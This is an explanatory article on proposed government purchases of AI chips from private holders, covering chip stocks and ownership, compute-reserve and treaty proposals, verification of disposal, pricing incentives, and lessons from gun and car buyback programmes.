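# Government purchase of AI chips and computing power from private holders

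## AI chips, who holds them, and the proposals to buy them out

A government purchase of AI chips is a programme in which a state pays private holders to hand over the specialised processors that train and run AI, or to put them under supervision. The usual aim is to slow AI development or make it visible enough to regulate. Such a programme is called a buyback whether or not holders can refuse. No government has yet run one for AI chips. The direct literature consists of a handful of proposals, each a few paragraphs long in a work on a broader subject, so predictions of how a purchase would go have to rely on the record of buybacks of guns, old cars, fishing boats, broadcast licences, power plants and missiles.

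*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard case for targeting chips rather than AI's other ingredients. AI needs data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Anyone with a copy of a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model can make another. Chips are physical objects that draw a lot of power and that inspectors can count, and only a few companies can make them. A state that buys a chip also deprives everyone else of it, which buying a copy of an algorithm would not do. The paper acknowledges a gap in this argument, which is that some narrow systems may be dangerous while using far less compute than the leading models. Buying data-centre chips would do little about those systems.

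### What an AI chip is, and why AI needs so many

Examples of AI chips include Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper families, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. One chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them. Nvidia's are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for computer games. Drawing images and AI both require a huge number of simple calculations done at the same time.

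Engineers measure the computation used to train an AI model in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. According to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*, OpenAI's GPT-2 took an estimated 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and GPT-4 an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵, almost ten thousand times as many. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a single H100, the Nvidia chip the field uses as a yardstick, would take about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, training GPT-4 on one H100 would take about 670 years. A hundred thousand H100s, which Construction Physics gives as the size of a typical AI data centre, could in theory do it in two and a half days.

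AI developers use chips both to train new models and to run many copies of existing ones to answer users, which is called inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between inference and research (including training). The same chips can do either job, so a government that removes chips to slow the training of new models also removes capacity that could serve existing ones, unless it finds a way to distinguish the two uses.

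Chips differ considerably in computing power, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of capacity. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it as a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, but serving users also depends on memory and on how fast chips pass data to one another. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the world's capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, while its capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press account of those estimates, attributes half of the arithmetic but about 73% of the agent capacity to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A government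 that bought every chip in the world except the Blackwells would have removed half of all compute by the usual count, but only about a quarter of the capacity to run agents. The agent figures are calculations about hardware, and in a test with one real model, Nvidia's GB300 reached around half of its calculated throughput. Still, a programme that sets its targets in H100-equivalents and pays by the unit would tend to collect old chips.

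### How much there is

The stock of AI chips is all the chips in existence at a given moment, and the flow is what makers add to it in a quarter or a year. A government can buy from either. The stock of AI chips is not much larger than the flow, unlike the stock of most goods.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about three times the figure a year earlier. Some of those chips were not yet installed. If installation takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, some 16 million. If it takes two quarters, they were those sold by the end of June, some 12 million. The total grew 2.6-fold in the year after June 2025, which brings it to about 31 million by mid-2026, though this figure is rough because it is calculated from rounded estimates.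 Most of Epoch AI's intervals for individual chip types span a factor of two. The sales data also omit smaller manufacturers and do not deduct scrapped chips, though scrapping can't have made much difference yet because the stock is so young.

On these figures, makers sold about 19 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026, more than in all previous years combined. In the last quarter of 2025, according to a chart in Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000, a total of about 4.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Google's chips alone had reached 2 million by the third quarter of 2026, and that the capacity sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

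Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Part of that goes to buildings and power equipment, but a government that wanted more than a token share of new production would still be buying on that scale.

The US government is the only one that could buy most of the world's AI chips without going outside its own territory. About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to the customs-based count in Epoch AI's database. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, accurate only to within an order of magnitude. That estimate is meant to include smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

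### Owner, customer, lender, landlord

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google held about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth, which leaves roughly 7 million H100-equivalents among the other three.

Most of these owners are not the companies people have in mind when they talk about slowing AI down. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. They rent it instead, chiefly from the hyperscalers and from smaller firms such as CoreWeave whose whole business is renting out AI chips. The table compares what each group owned at the end of 2025 with what its leading AI developer used, in H100-equivalents. The Google and Meta holdings come from the newsletter on frontier labs and include chips not yet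 installed. The usage figures come from the users explorer.

| Company | Owned | Used by its frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 1.58 million (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 1.00 million (Meta Superintelligence Labs) |
| OpenAI | very little | 1.74 million |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.19 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | most of what it used | 0.62 million |

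The right-hand column adds up to about 6.1 million, between two-fifths and half of the chips then running. The estimates are uncertain (DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million), but Epoch AI also concludes that the five together probably had less than half of the world's compute. The rest is used to recommend videos and advertisements, run models from smaller developers, and do work in biology and robotics. A government that bought chips without checking how they were used would affect Instagram's feed as well as the laboratories it was worried about.

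Four parties can have a stake in the same chip: its owner, a cloud customer who rents time on it, a lender that holds it as security for a loan, and a landlord, usually a data-centre developer, that owns the building or a share of the whole venture. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions joint ownership with developers or outside investors in some of xAI's data centres, clusters that a technology company owns outright but has pledged against debt, and Microsoft acquiring compute from smaller clouds and renting it to its own customers.

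The company that owns AI chips can be different from the one that uses them, as at Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's xAI built the site to train its own models. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to its competitor Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. If a government bought those chips, the owner, SpaceXAI, would receive the payment and Anthropic would lose the capacity. Any lender or landlord would be left with a claim on chips that were no longer there.

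A buyer can't work from the published estimates, because Epoch AI attributes ownership informally, without legal or financial criteria, and puts a significant minority of the stock under "Other". A purchase programme would need a register of chips and their owners. Sastry and colleagues list an international registry of AI chips among their policy options, though for reasons unrelated to compensation.

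### A reserve for new chips

The most developed proposal comes from the same paper. Sastry and colleagues first consider a simpler idea, a legal limit on how many AI chips makers may produce each year, but they object to it for several reasons. It would raise prices, which would most hurt buyers who already struggle to pay. It would probably cut chipmakers' profits and turn powerful companies into permanent opponents. It would discourage investment in new factories, which take years to build, so a government that changed its mind could not restore output quickly. It would also give the government hardly any say over who gets the chips that are still made.

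Their alternative is a compute reserve. One or more governments would buy most or all of the cutting-edge chips from the leading manufacturers at fair market value, probably without expropriation. One legal route they name is the Defense Production Act, which lets the American government have its orders filled ahead of others. The reserve would then resell the chips or lease out time on them, and it would set the pace of AI progress by deciding how many to release. It could refuse large orders from unvetted buyers. Manufacturers would still be paid, so they would still have a reason to build factories.

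A footnote gives an example in which the reserve reviews the evidence every six months. At its first review it finds that AI is moving somewhat too fast for society to adapt, so it fills only half of each order from the past six months, buys the other half itself and holds it for at least six more months. Under that rule, the reserve would have kept 5.5 million of the roughly 11 million H100-equivalents that makers are estimated to have sold in the first half of 2026. The world stock would still have grown by more than a quarter in those six months, from 20 million to about 25 million, instead of reaching 31 million. According to the paper, the reserve would not roll AI back. It would let total compute keep rising, leave existing compute alone, and affect algorithms and data only indirectly.

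Sastry and colleagues compare the reserve with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the OPEC oil cartel and central banks. Unlike oil, chips lose value as newer ones come out, so a reserve that only stores them loses money every month. But chips can also be used without being used up. The paper suggests recovering some of the cost by letting people use the held chips for graphics, less risky AI projects or an international research project. Someone would then have to monitor what the chips compute to check that the AI projects really are less risky. The government may not need to own the chips if this monitoring works, and the reserve becomes a subsidised cloud computing service if it doesn't.

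The authors also raise other objections to the reserve. It would add a very large buyer to the market and so would likely push up the price of compute, unless the buyer grew so dominant that it could bargain the price down. It would need a great deal of capital at the start, and the industry's spending is now nearing $1 trillion a year. It would also give a few officials control over the speed of a technical field, a power that the authors note societies rarely entrust to policymakers. The authors disagree about whether any of the mechanisms they describe would be desirable, and they offer the reserve as an illustration.

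Buying from manufacturers suits Nvidia and AMD, which sell chips to outside customers, but it works less well for Google's TPUs, and this problem has grown since 2024. Google designs TPUs itself and pays partners such as Broadcom to supply them, and until 2026 it was the chips' only direct customer. According to figures for the fourth quarter of 2025, Google accounted for more than a fifth of new compute. To cover TPUs, the reserve would have to intervene between Google and its own supplier, and "fair market value" is hard to apply to chips that have barely had a market.

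### Payment as a way of finding chips

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want much more than a slowdown. Their draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring. These limits would last until superintelligent AI can be made safe, which could take decades.

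Enforcing those limits requires knowing where the chips are, so every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would be monitored. Most data centres with more than 10,000 could stay where they are, with inspectors, cameras and tamper-proof equipment added. Clusters below 1,000 would move into a manageable number of secure sites. Individuals and companies may keep ownership of their chips and continue using them for permitted work such as inference.

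Under "storage and compensation programs", governments could buy chips outright and place them in a monitored site, or owners could keep control of their chips and house them there, perhaps in return for cheap electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them and uses them in secret. Owners of any cluster above the threshold are legally required to report it, whether or not anybody pays them.

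Two tables in the draft rate each method of locating chips by the size of cluster it suits, one for a government's search of its own territory and one for other countries checking its work. The ratings for compensation are these:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration | Use in the domestic search | Use in international checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
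| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 | none | some |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | none | some |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | some | some |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | high | some |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | high | some |
| 1 | 32 years | never | none | none |

"Some" means that a method is somewhat useful but that nobody should rely on it. For clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or fewer, the authorities' deadline for registering each size of cluster falls at about the time a cluster of that size could have finished a forbidden training run.

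The pattern makes sense because the payment is meant to reveal chips that governments would otherwise struggle to find. They can find a data centre with 10,000 chips without paying its owner, since it shows up on satellite images, draws as much power as a factory and belongs to a known company. Satellites and electricity records are useless for finding a hundred chips in the back room of a start-up, and the other methods that rate highly at that size include sting operations and surveillance of the black market. An offer of cash looks cheap and less intrusive by comparison. The modest rating in the international column probably reflects a by-product of such programmes, since governments can share the resulting inventories with foreign inspectors.

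Scher and colleagues write that these compensation programmes could account for a large fraction of the domestic effort. That can be true of the number of sites but not the number of chips, because by their own account the vast majority of chips sit in relatively few large facilities, for which the domestic table leaves compensation blank. The public money would go to small holders, in modest amounts. The owner of a 100,000-chip data centre, forbidden to train anything above the limit, would lose far more and, under the programmes listed in the table, would get nothing. The companies concerned would certainly ask a court whether a state may impose such a loss without paying.

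### Buying out the industry

A government could go further and try to remove both the chips and the means of making more. A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany control most of the essential steps (design, fabrication, and the lithography machines that print the circuits). Governments would buy these companies out, or at least compensate them for closing the relevant lines of business. A separate buyback would pay people, possibly at a large mark-up, for handing over chips missing from official records. The authorities would then have to keep anyone from restarting production, which means monitoring the engineers who know how to do it.

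An early buyout could spare the government from having to monitor everybody's computers, which it would end up doing if the chips stayed in circulation while dangerous AI became cheaper to build. Nearly all of the chips are now in buildings that are hard to hide, so removing them at this stage would limit the monitoring to one industry.

The proposal is so far an outline, without prices or a list of companies, and its two payments would buy very different things. A buyout would affect the supply of new chips. Most of the price would be for future production, which investors value according to their expectations for the AI boom, and the sellers include some of the most valuable companies in the world. The factories that make AI chips also make processors for phones and laptops, so a government would have to close only part of a plant or accept the loss of its other production.

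The buyback of unrecorded chips is much smaller. Scher and colleagues guess that smugglers have moved between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the top of that range is about 5% of the world stock at the end of 2025, though Epoch AI points out that a million H100s in a single laboratory would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4. The mark-up makes sense because holders whom nobody has found can keep using their chips, and the market price gives them no reason to come forward. But an American programme could not reach smuggled chips in China, so the Chinese government would have to run that buyback and pay for it.

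### Purchases with the opposite aim

Governments already buy AI chips, or plan to, for reasons opposite to those for a buyout. In June 2026 Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, was due to announce "strategic purchases" of chips from British companies. The Next Web's *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* describes the worry that Britain is losing its chip companies. SoftBank bought the chip designer Graphcore in 2024, Qualcomm bought Alphawave for $2.4 billion a year later, and Arm, Britain's most valuable chip designer, chose New York for its main stock listing. Guaranteed state orders are meant to give the next such company a reason to stay. The target is 5% of the world chip market, or about £37 billion in revenue.

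Similarly, the state funds public research computing so that more people can use more chips. Kendall announced £1 billion in January 2026 to expand Britain's research compute twentyfold, and six British companies already have access to government-funded supercomputers.

At the moment of sale, a British strategic purchase would be hard to distinguish from a purchase by a compute reserve. In both cases a government pays a chip company the market price for new hardware, and the order helps the company finance its next product. Sastry and colleagues count that incentive as a merit of their reserve, because it leaves the world able to make more chips later if they are needed. For a government that wants fewer chips in the world, it is a drawback. A buyback from existing owners has the same drawback to some degree if the owners spend the money on replacements.

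## What the government buys and what happens to it afterwards

In a buyback, the government could pay for a chip, the building that houses it, time on it, the right to buy it later, or the owner's promise not to train models on it. When the seller gives up less, the government should have to pay less, but it has to do more checking afterwards.

### From the chip to a promise about the chip

If the government buys the chip itself, it can decide whether the chip runs and for whom. The seller keeps the building, the power connection, the staff and the customers, so it can fill the empty racks with new hardware unless the contract forbids that.

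Buying the whole data centre closes that gap, and the seller keeps only its engineers, its software and any models it has trained. The government also takes on the site's tenants and probably a lot of equipment it doesn't need. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep AI chips apart from other computers because mixed sites are harder to inspect, but they accept that the two often share a building today.

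The government could instead rent computing time, and either leave the chips idle or give the time to users it approves. The owner gets the hardware back when the contract ends. Renting suits a pause of a few months because nobody has to move or store anything, but the government has to keep paying for as long as it rents. Anthropic's deal for the Colossus sites, at up to $15 billion a year, gives some idea of the competing bids a government would face.

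An option is the right to buy at an agreed price up to an agreed date, in return for a fee now. The owner keeps using the chip and earning income from it. The government gains no control today, but it knows what it would pay if it had to act quickly after an accident, when prices might jump. Because chips lose value, the agreed price would have to fall over time. If the agreed price is $20,000 and the chip now resells for $10,000, the government would do better to buy on the open market, and it has wasted the fee.

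Finally, the government could pay the owner to stop training models on the chip. Landowners make a similar deal when they accept money not to build on a field. The owner keeps the chip and everything it earns from inference, so this should be the cheapest purchase that restricts the chip's use immediately. The promise is worth little unless inspectors can tell training from inference. Scher and colleagues suggest measuring power, heat and network traffic, rerunning some of the owner's declared work to check the results, and slowing the links between chips so that the chips can answer users but can't easily train a large model together. Sastry and colleagues discuss building a limit on these links into the chips, but call such mechanisms highly speculative and unproven. If the checks fail, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires the chips to be switched off, which would leave them idle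 even though the government had paid only to stop training.

A cheaper option for small holders is to pay them to keep their chips somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests offering universities and start-ups tax incentives or help with infrastructure if they move their chips into large data centres, or providing public computing cheap enough that they never need their own chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and proposes limiting direct sales to small buyers and steering them to the cloud, because chips spread among many small owners are much harder to collect later. Neither measure reduces the total amount of compute, but both would leave the government with fewer sellers to find in a future buyback.

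### Which chips qualify

No clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so Scher and colleagues define coverage by speed. They set one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. To compare chips that use other number formats, they multiply operations per second by the number of bits in each number, which gives the H100 a score of 15,840 (990 × 16).

A test based on speed alone would also cover gaming hardware. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre chips and arguably give more computation for the money. The paper still considers it likely that regulators will exempt them, because recalling the cards already in people's homes would probably be impractical and anyone who tried to collect enough of them to matter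 would be conspicuous. Under that exemption, malicious actors could still get enough compute to run models, or to adapt existing ones with a little further training.

Scher and colleagues set their threshold at 16 H100-equivalents partly so that few individuals would cross it by accident, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. Running at half their rated speed, those chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which training runs start to need approval. Chips count as one cluster if they share a building or if fast links connect them, and owners may not split a cluster to avoid the rule.

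Owners have a reason to split up their chips if crossing the threshold brings only inspections, but if it brings payment, a company with 12 H100s might buy five more to qualify. The same problem arose in the first American gun buyback, in Baltimore in 1974, where the police paid $50 for any gun. *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* (Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, 2021) reports that a federal agency refused to fund an extension, partly because people could buy guns for less than $50 and sell them to the police at a profit. A chip agency could avoid most of this problem by paying only for chips that the seller already owned when the programme was announced.

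A government buying chips needs records of them. Under the draft treaty, governments would register each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and serial numbers within 120 days and update the entries at least every 90 days. A buyer would also need the consent of any lender that holds the chips as security. Without that consent, it could pay the owner and then face a claim from the lender.

Strict paperwork requirements exclude the holders a government may most want to reach. Australia's new national gun buyback pays only for lawfully held guns, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs, while people with illegal guns can hand them in under an amnesty without payment. The same rule for chips would exclude smuggled hardware, which the buyback of unrecorded chips is meant to collect. But if an agency pays more for undocumented chips, ordinary owners have a reason to hide their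 documents. The agency would have to check every such chip against the manufacturer's sales records and pay only the normal price when the records lead back to the seller.

### Destroy, store, supervise or resell

Once it has the chips, the agency can do one of four things with them.

| Disposal | Cost recovered | Can the government reverse it? | Compute left with the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | scrap value at most | no | none |
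| Sealed storage | resale value, which falls every year, less the cost of storage | yes, but the chips age | an idle stock |
| Supervised use | fees for permitted work | yes | a working stock |
| Lease or resale | potentially most of the purchase price | leases yes, sales only by buying again | whatever it has not sold |

Destroying the chips is the most expensive choice and the hardest for a later government to reverse, which may be an advantage if the worry is what that government would do with them. Storage could waste most of the chips' value, even though it seems like a compromise. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts only a few years, so one sealed in a warehouse for three years could be nearly worthless when it is taken out.

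Storing the chips makes more sense as a way to wait for better controls. Engineers may be able to build chips that reliably report where they are and what they are doing. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that developing these would take two to five years. They think refitting existing chips might take one or two years if governments were already tracking them. An agency could store chips, refit them and then release them for supervised use.

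Sastry and colleagues worry about the last column of the table. Control over computing is fairly widely distributed today, and they warn that governments have used centralised power to suppress dissent and entrench inequality, and that companies may try to steer a powerful agency for their own ends. A successor government could also switch on chips that were bought as a precaution and left idle, and use them to keep up with AI developments elsewhere. South Korea had that aim in February 2025, when it planned to secure 10,000 advanced processors within the year (Fortune, 2025).

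One safeguard would be to make the chips run only when several parties have approved the work with cryptographic signatures, much as nuclear weapons have locks that require more than one person. Sastry and colleagues mention this for risky training runs, but point out that it also gives a great deal of power to everyone with a veto. Destroying the chips avoids that problem, and chips kept in supervised use can still be destroyed later. The commentary on the draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It says one reason for gathering chips in declared sites is that other countries could destroy them more easily there if a government persistently broke the agreement.

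### Checking what arrives and what leaves

A seller could deliver an old chip with a new label. To catch this, the agency would compare the serial number with the manufacturer's sales records, then time the chip on a standard calculation, which an older chip would run too slowly. Testing a random sample would be enough to detect a large fraud. If one chip in twenty is fake or dead, a sample of 60 from a large delivery will include at least one bad chip about 95% of the time. The agency would still have to test the rest of a suspect delivery before paying for it.

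Showing that chips have gone out of use takes longer. Scher and colleagues would require two weeks' notice before anyone moves a chip. Inspectors could watch the transfer and ask for a record of everyone who handled the chip. They would also supervise and certify its destruction, and nobody could salvage parts without permission. It also helps to have different bodies pay for the chips and destroy them. The Australian government's PM Transcripts describe this arrangement for guns, in which the states collect and pay for them and the federal police destroy them.

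The agency needs to keep checking that stored chips are switched off. The nuclear inspectorate already does something similar, with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to a count quoted by Scher and colleagues. The agency should also monitor power demand at the seller's data centre. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so removing 10,000 busy ones should cut demand by at least 7 megawatts. If demand doesn't fall, the seller has either replaced the chips or never handed over the ones it was using.

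Broken chips are also worth buying. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Without that rule, an owner could report a working chip as scrap and keep it, or sell a damaged one to a repair shop that supplies smugglers. A modest payment gives the owner a reason to hand the chip in. The payment has to exceed what a repairer would offer, but if it is close to the price of a working chip, people will collect broken ones to sell to the government. The agency should leave these purchases out of its count of computing power removed, because broken chips compute nothing.

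### Why one price per chip brings in the worst chips

An owner will sell if the payment is higher than the lowest amount they would accept. That amount is low for a chip that is old, idle or faulty and high for a new one that is rented out around the clock. If the government offers the same sum for any chip, owners of the worst hardware have the most to gain. They can also sell fastest, because they have no customers to move to other machines.

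Suppose private owners hold three kinds of chip. The numbers are invented but plausible enough to show how much the unit of payment matters.

| | Old chips | H100s | New chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in private hands | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| H100-equivalents per working chip | 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Share in working order | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Asking price | $2,000 | $18,000 | $45,000 |

The government has $300 million and offers $20,000 per chip, enough for 15,000 chips. An owner who sells an old chip to the government gets $18,000 more than the asking price. The owner of an H100 gets only $2,000 more, and owners of new chips don't sell because they would lose $25,000 on each. If the owners of old chips sell first, the government spends its whole budget on old chips. About 11,250 of the 15,000 work, and at 0.2 H100-equivalents each, they provide 2,250 H100-equivalents of computing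 power.

Suppose the government instead offers $20,000 per H100-equivalent of working capacity. An owner would get $4,000 for a working old chip, $20,000 for an H100 and $50,000 for a new chip, so every owner of a working chip has a reason to sell. The budget would buy 15,000 H100-equivalents whichever chips are sold, nearly seven times as much as under the previous offer. Owners of old chips would still tend to sell first. Buying all 15,000 working old chips would cost $60 million and remove 3,000 H100-equivalents, and the other $240 million would buy 12,000 H100-equivalents of the newer types.

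The agency might notice that it was overpaying and cut the price per chip to $2,500. It would then get all 20,000 old chips for $50 million, or about $16,700 per working H100-equivalent, a better rate than in the second scheme. But no owner of an H100 would sell at $2,500, so the remaining $250 million would go unspent.

An agency that pays for working capacity pays as much for an idle chip as for a busy one. It could ask for usage records and pay less for idle chips, but their owners could start using them at any time, so ignoring them isn't safe. Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents also understates how much better the newest chips are at running AI agents.

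Gun buybacks show the same selection. Studies cited by Ferrazares and colleagues found that the guns people sell tend to be older and less reliable than average, and that most sellers come from groups with a low risk of committing crimes. In Seattle's 1992 buyback, the average participant was 51 years old and 17% of the guns did not work.

### What earlier programmes achieved

In July and August 2009, the American government paid people $3,500 to $4,500 to scrap an old, inefficient car and buy a more efficient new one. The vouchers cost $2.85 billion in total, according to Pomerleau's *Cash for Clunkers*. The program's main purpose was to stimulate the economy, so economists studied what happened to car sales.

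Mian and Sufi (2012), in *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, compared cities that had many eligible "clunkers" in the summer of 2008 with cities that had few. They estimated that the programme caused 370,000 additional purchases in its two months, at about $7,700 in vouchers each. Over the next ten months, though, people in cities with many clunkers bought fewer cars, which offset most of the gain, because they had mostly bought a little earlier than planned. Hoekstra and Puller, in *Cash for Corollas*, compared households on either side of the programme's eligibility cut-off and found that nearly 60% of the subsidies went to households that would have bought a car in those two months anyway. The rest brought their purchase forward by no more than eight months.

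Both results are about new cars, while the old chips are what matter in a chip buyback. The car programme also required everyone to buy a replacement, a condition that would add compute in a chip programme. The point about timing still applies. If a company plans to scrap a chip in six months and the government buys it now, the purchase removes only six months of an old chip's work, regardless of the price. Because chips have short lives, this could be true of many of the first ones the government buys.

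The evidence on American gun buybacks appears even less encouraging. Ferrazares and colleagues used crime reports from 245 police agencies between 1991 and 2015, each serving at least 50,000 people, and found no sign that city buybacks reduced gun crime. In the version published in 2025, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, a fall of more than 1.2% in the year after a buyback. They also found no effect on gun suicides or homicides. The working paper reported a small rise in gun crime in the first two months.

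However, these programmes were tiny. Cities typically paid $25 to $200 a gun and destroyed 1,000 or fewer, in a country with about 393 million guns. Wheeler (2022), who doubts that buybacks are a good use of police money, estimates that they would have to be about 20 times larger for a study to detect any effect on a city's crime. The null result is therefore strong evidence against another small buyback but weak evidence about a large one. If a chip buyback collected a few thousand old processors, its effect on the pace of AI development would be just as hard to detect.

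Australia ran a much larger buyback after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996. The government banned several types of gun, including self-loading rifles and pump-action shotguns, and bought back over 640,000 weapons, around a fifth of all privately owned guns, for about $230 million. New buyers had to show a legitimate need and wait 28 days.

Researchers still disagree about how much Australia's gun buyback achieved. Leigh and Neill compared Australian states and found that handing in 3,500 more guns per 100,000 people was associated with a fall of 45% to 78% in the rate of gun suicides. Chapman and colleagues later found that the same method also showed a fall in deaths not involving guns, which suggests that something else was changing or that the method can't isolate the buyback's effect. Taylor and Li found that armed robberies and attempted murders fell relative to sexual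 assaults, which they assumed the gun supply did not affect. None of these studies shows the effect of the payments alone, because the bans and new licensing rules began at the same time.

There are good reasons to expect more from Australia's programme than from Seattle's. Owners could not legally keep a banned rifle, so the programme reached rifles in good condition as well as poor ones. Nor could they legally use the money to buy another of the same type, even in the next town. Australia also had no gun manufacturers and imported only about 30,000 guns a year, so the buyback removed roughly 21 years of imports. By comparison, a fifth of the world's AI chips in mid-2026 would equal about four months of sales. Even Australia's stock eventually grew back. *Australia gun buyback to start in November, PM Albanese says*, in The Straits Times, reports a record 4.1 million guns in 2025.

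That growth, and a shooting that killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in December 2025, led to the new national buyback. New South Wales set a start date of 2 November 2026. The state is limiting recreational hunters to four guns each, and most farmers and sport shooters to ten. Up to 274,000 of its more than one million registered guns could be eligible, according to Orange City Life's *Buyback looms as premier backs 'good people' with guns*. Unlike the 1996 ban, a cap on numbers lets owners choose which guns to give up. A hunter with seven guns will presumably hand in the three worst. A cap on the number of chips each company can hold would let companies do the same, but a buyback of a named model would not.

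A voluntary buyback can be close to compulsory, because owners who expect to lose the right to keep something will accept a price they would otherwise refuse. Western Australia, for example, ran six voluntary buybacks between February 2024 and January 2026 while it tightened its gun laws. The WA Government's *Buyback ends with more than 83,000 firearms surrendered* reports that people and dealers handed in 83,764 guns and that ownership fell by 24% in two years.

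It also matters whether owners expect the law to last. The first stage of New South Wales' gun buyback pays A$450 to A$1,000 depending on the type of gun, and a second stage in 2027 is due to pay up to A$10,000 for valuable ones. UA.News' *Gun buyback begins in New South Wales* reports that the state does not yet require existing owners to surrender anything, and that the opposition Coalition says it would lift the caps on farmers and sport shooters if it won office. A farmer who thinks the Coalition will win has good reason to wait before selling.

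## Whether compute is private property or a shared resource

A government can pay chip owners to give up compute, or it can charge them for using it. Which is fairer depends partly on what kind of good compute is. Economists classify goods by whether they are rival, meaning one person's use leaves less for everyone else, and whether they are excludable, meaning someone can keep other people from using them. Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who won a Nobel prize in economics for her work on fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, treated rivalry and excludability as matters of degree.

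| | Easy to keep people out | Hard to keep people out |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Private good: an AI chip | Common-pool resource: a fishery |
| **One person's use leaves as much for others** | Club good: an AI model that only subscribers can reach | Public good: a published algorithm |

An AI chip is a private good because it can't run one customer's job while running another's, and its owner can keep people from using it by locking the building or refusing a login. Traders already treat chip time as an ordinary commodity. According to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*, two large exchange operators, ICE and CME, plan to offer futures contracts on it, like those for oil.

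The models trained on chips are a different kind of good, because people can copy them. A model is a club good if a company keeps it on its own servers (though every answer still takes up chip time) and a public good if the company publishes it.

### The shared-risk argument

A fishing boat is a private good too, and fisheries show how private goods can use up a shared one. Nobody owns the fish until someone catches them, and each skipper who takes more leaves fewer for the others. Owners therefore buy more boats than the fishery can support. The argument for seeing chips in the same way rests on four claims:

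1. Society will accept only a limited amount of risk from advanced AI.
2. Every large training run uses up some of that amount.
3. Nobody can keep others from using it up.
4. The number of chips determines how much of this risk people can create.

If all four are true, the public has an interest in the total number of chips, even though each chip belongs to somebody.

It's reasonable to think that society can safely allow only so much AI training, but nobody knows how much. Fisheries scientists can estimate how many fish a fleet may take each year without shrinking the stock. AI researchers have no comparable estimate, and they disagree widely about how dangerous the technology is. A government would have to choose the limit politically, as it chooses a speed limit. It could also raise the limit by paying for safety research, since if each training run were safer, more could take place at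 the same total risk.

Whether one company's training reduces how much training others can safely do depends on how their risks are related. Suppose society will accept a 1% chance of catastrophe and each training run carries an independent 0.1% chance. Ten runs would use up almost all of that 1%, and a hundred would bring the chance to about 9.5%. But if the danger comes from a flaw in a method that every company uses, either all the runs are dangerous or none are, and ten runs are hardly riskier than one. The fishery comparison therefore fits independent accidents much better than a shared flaw.

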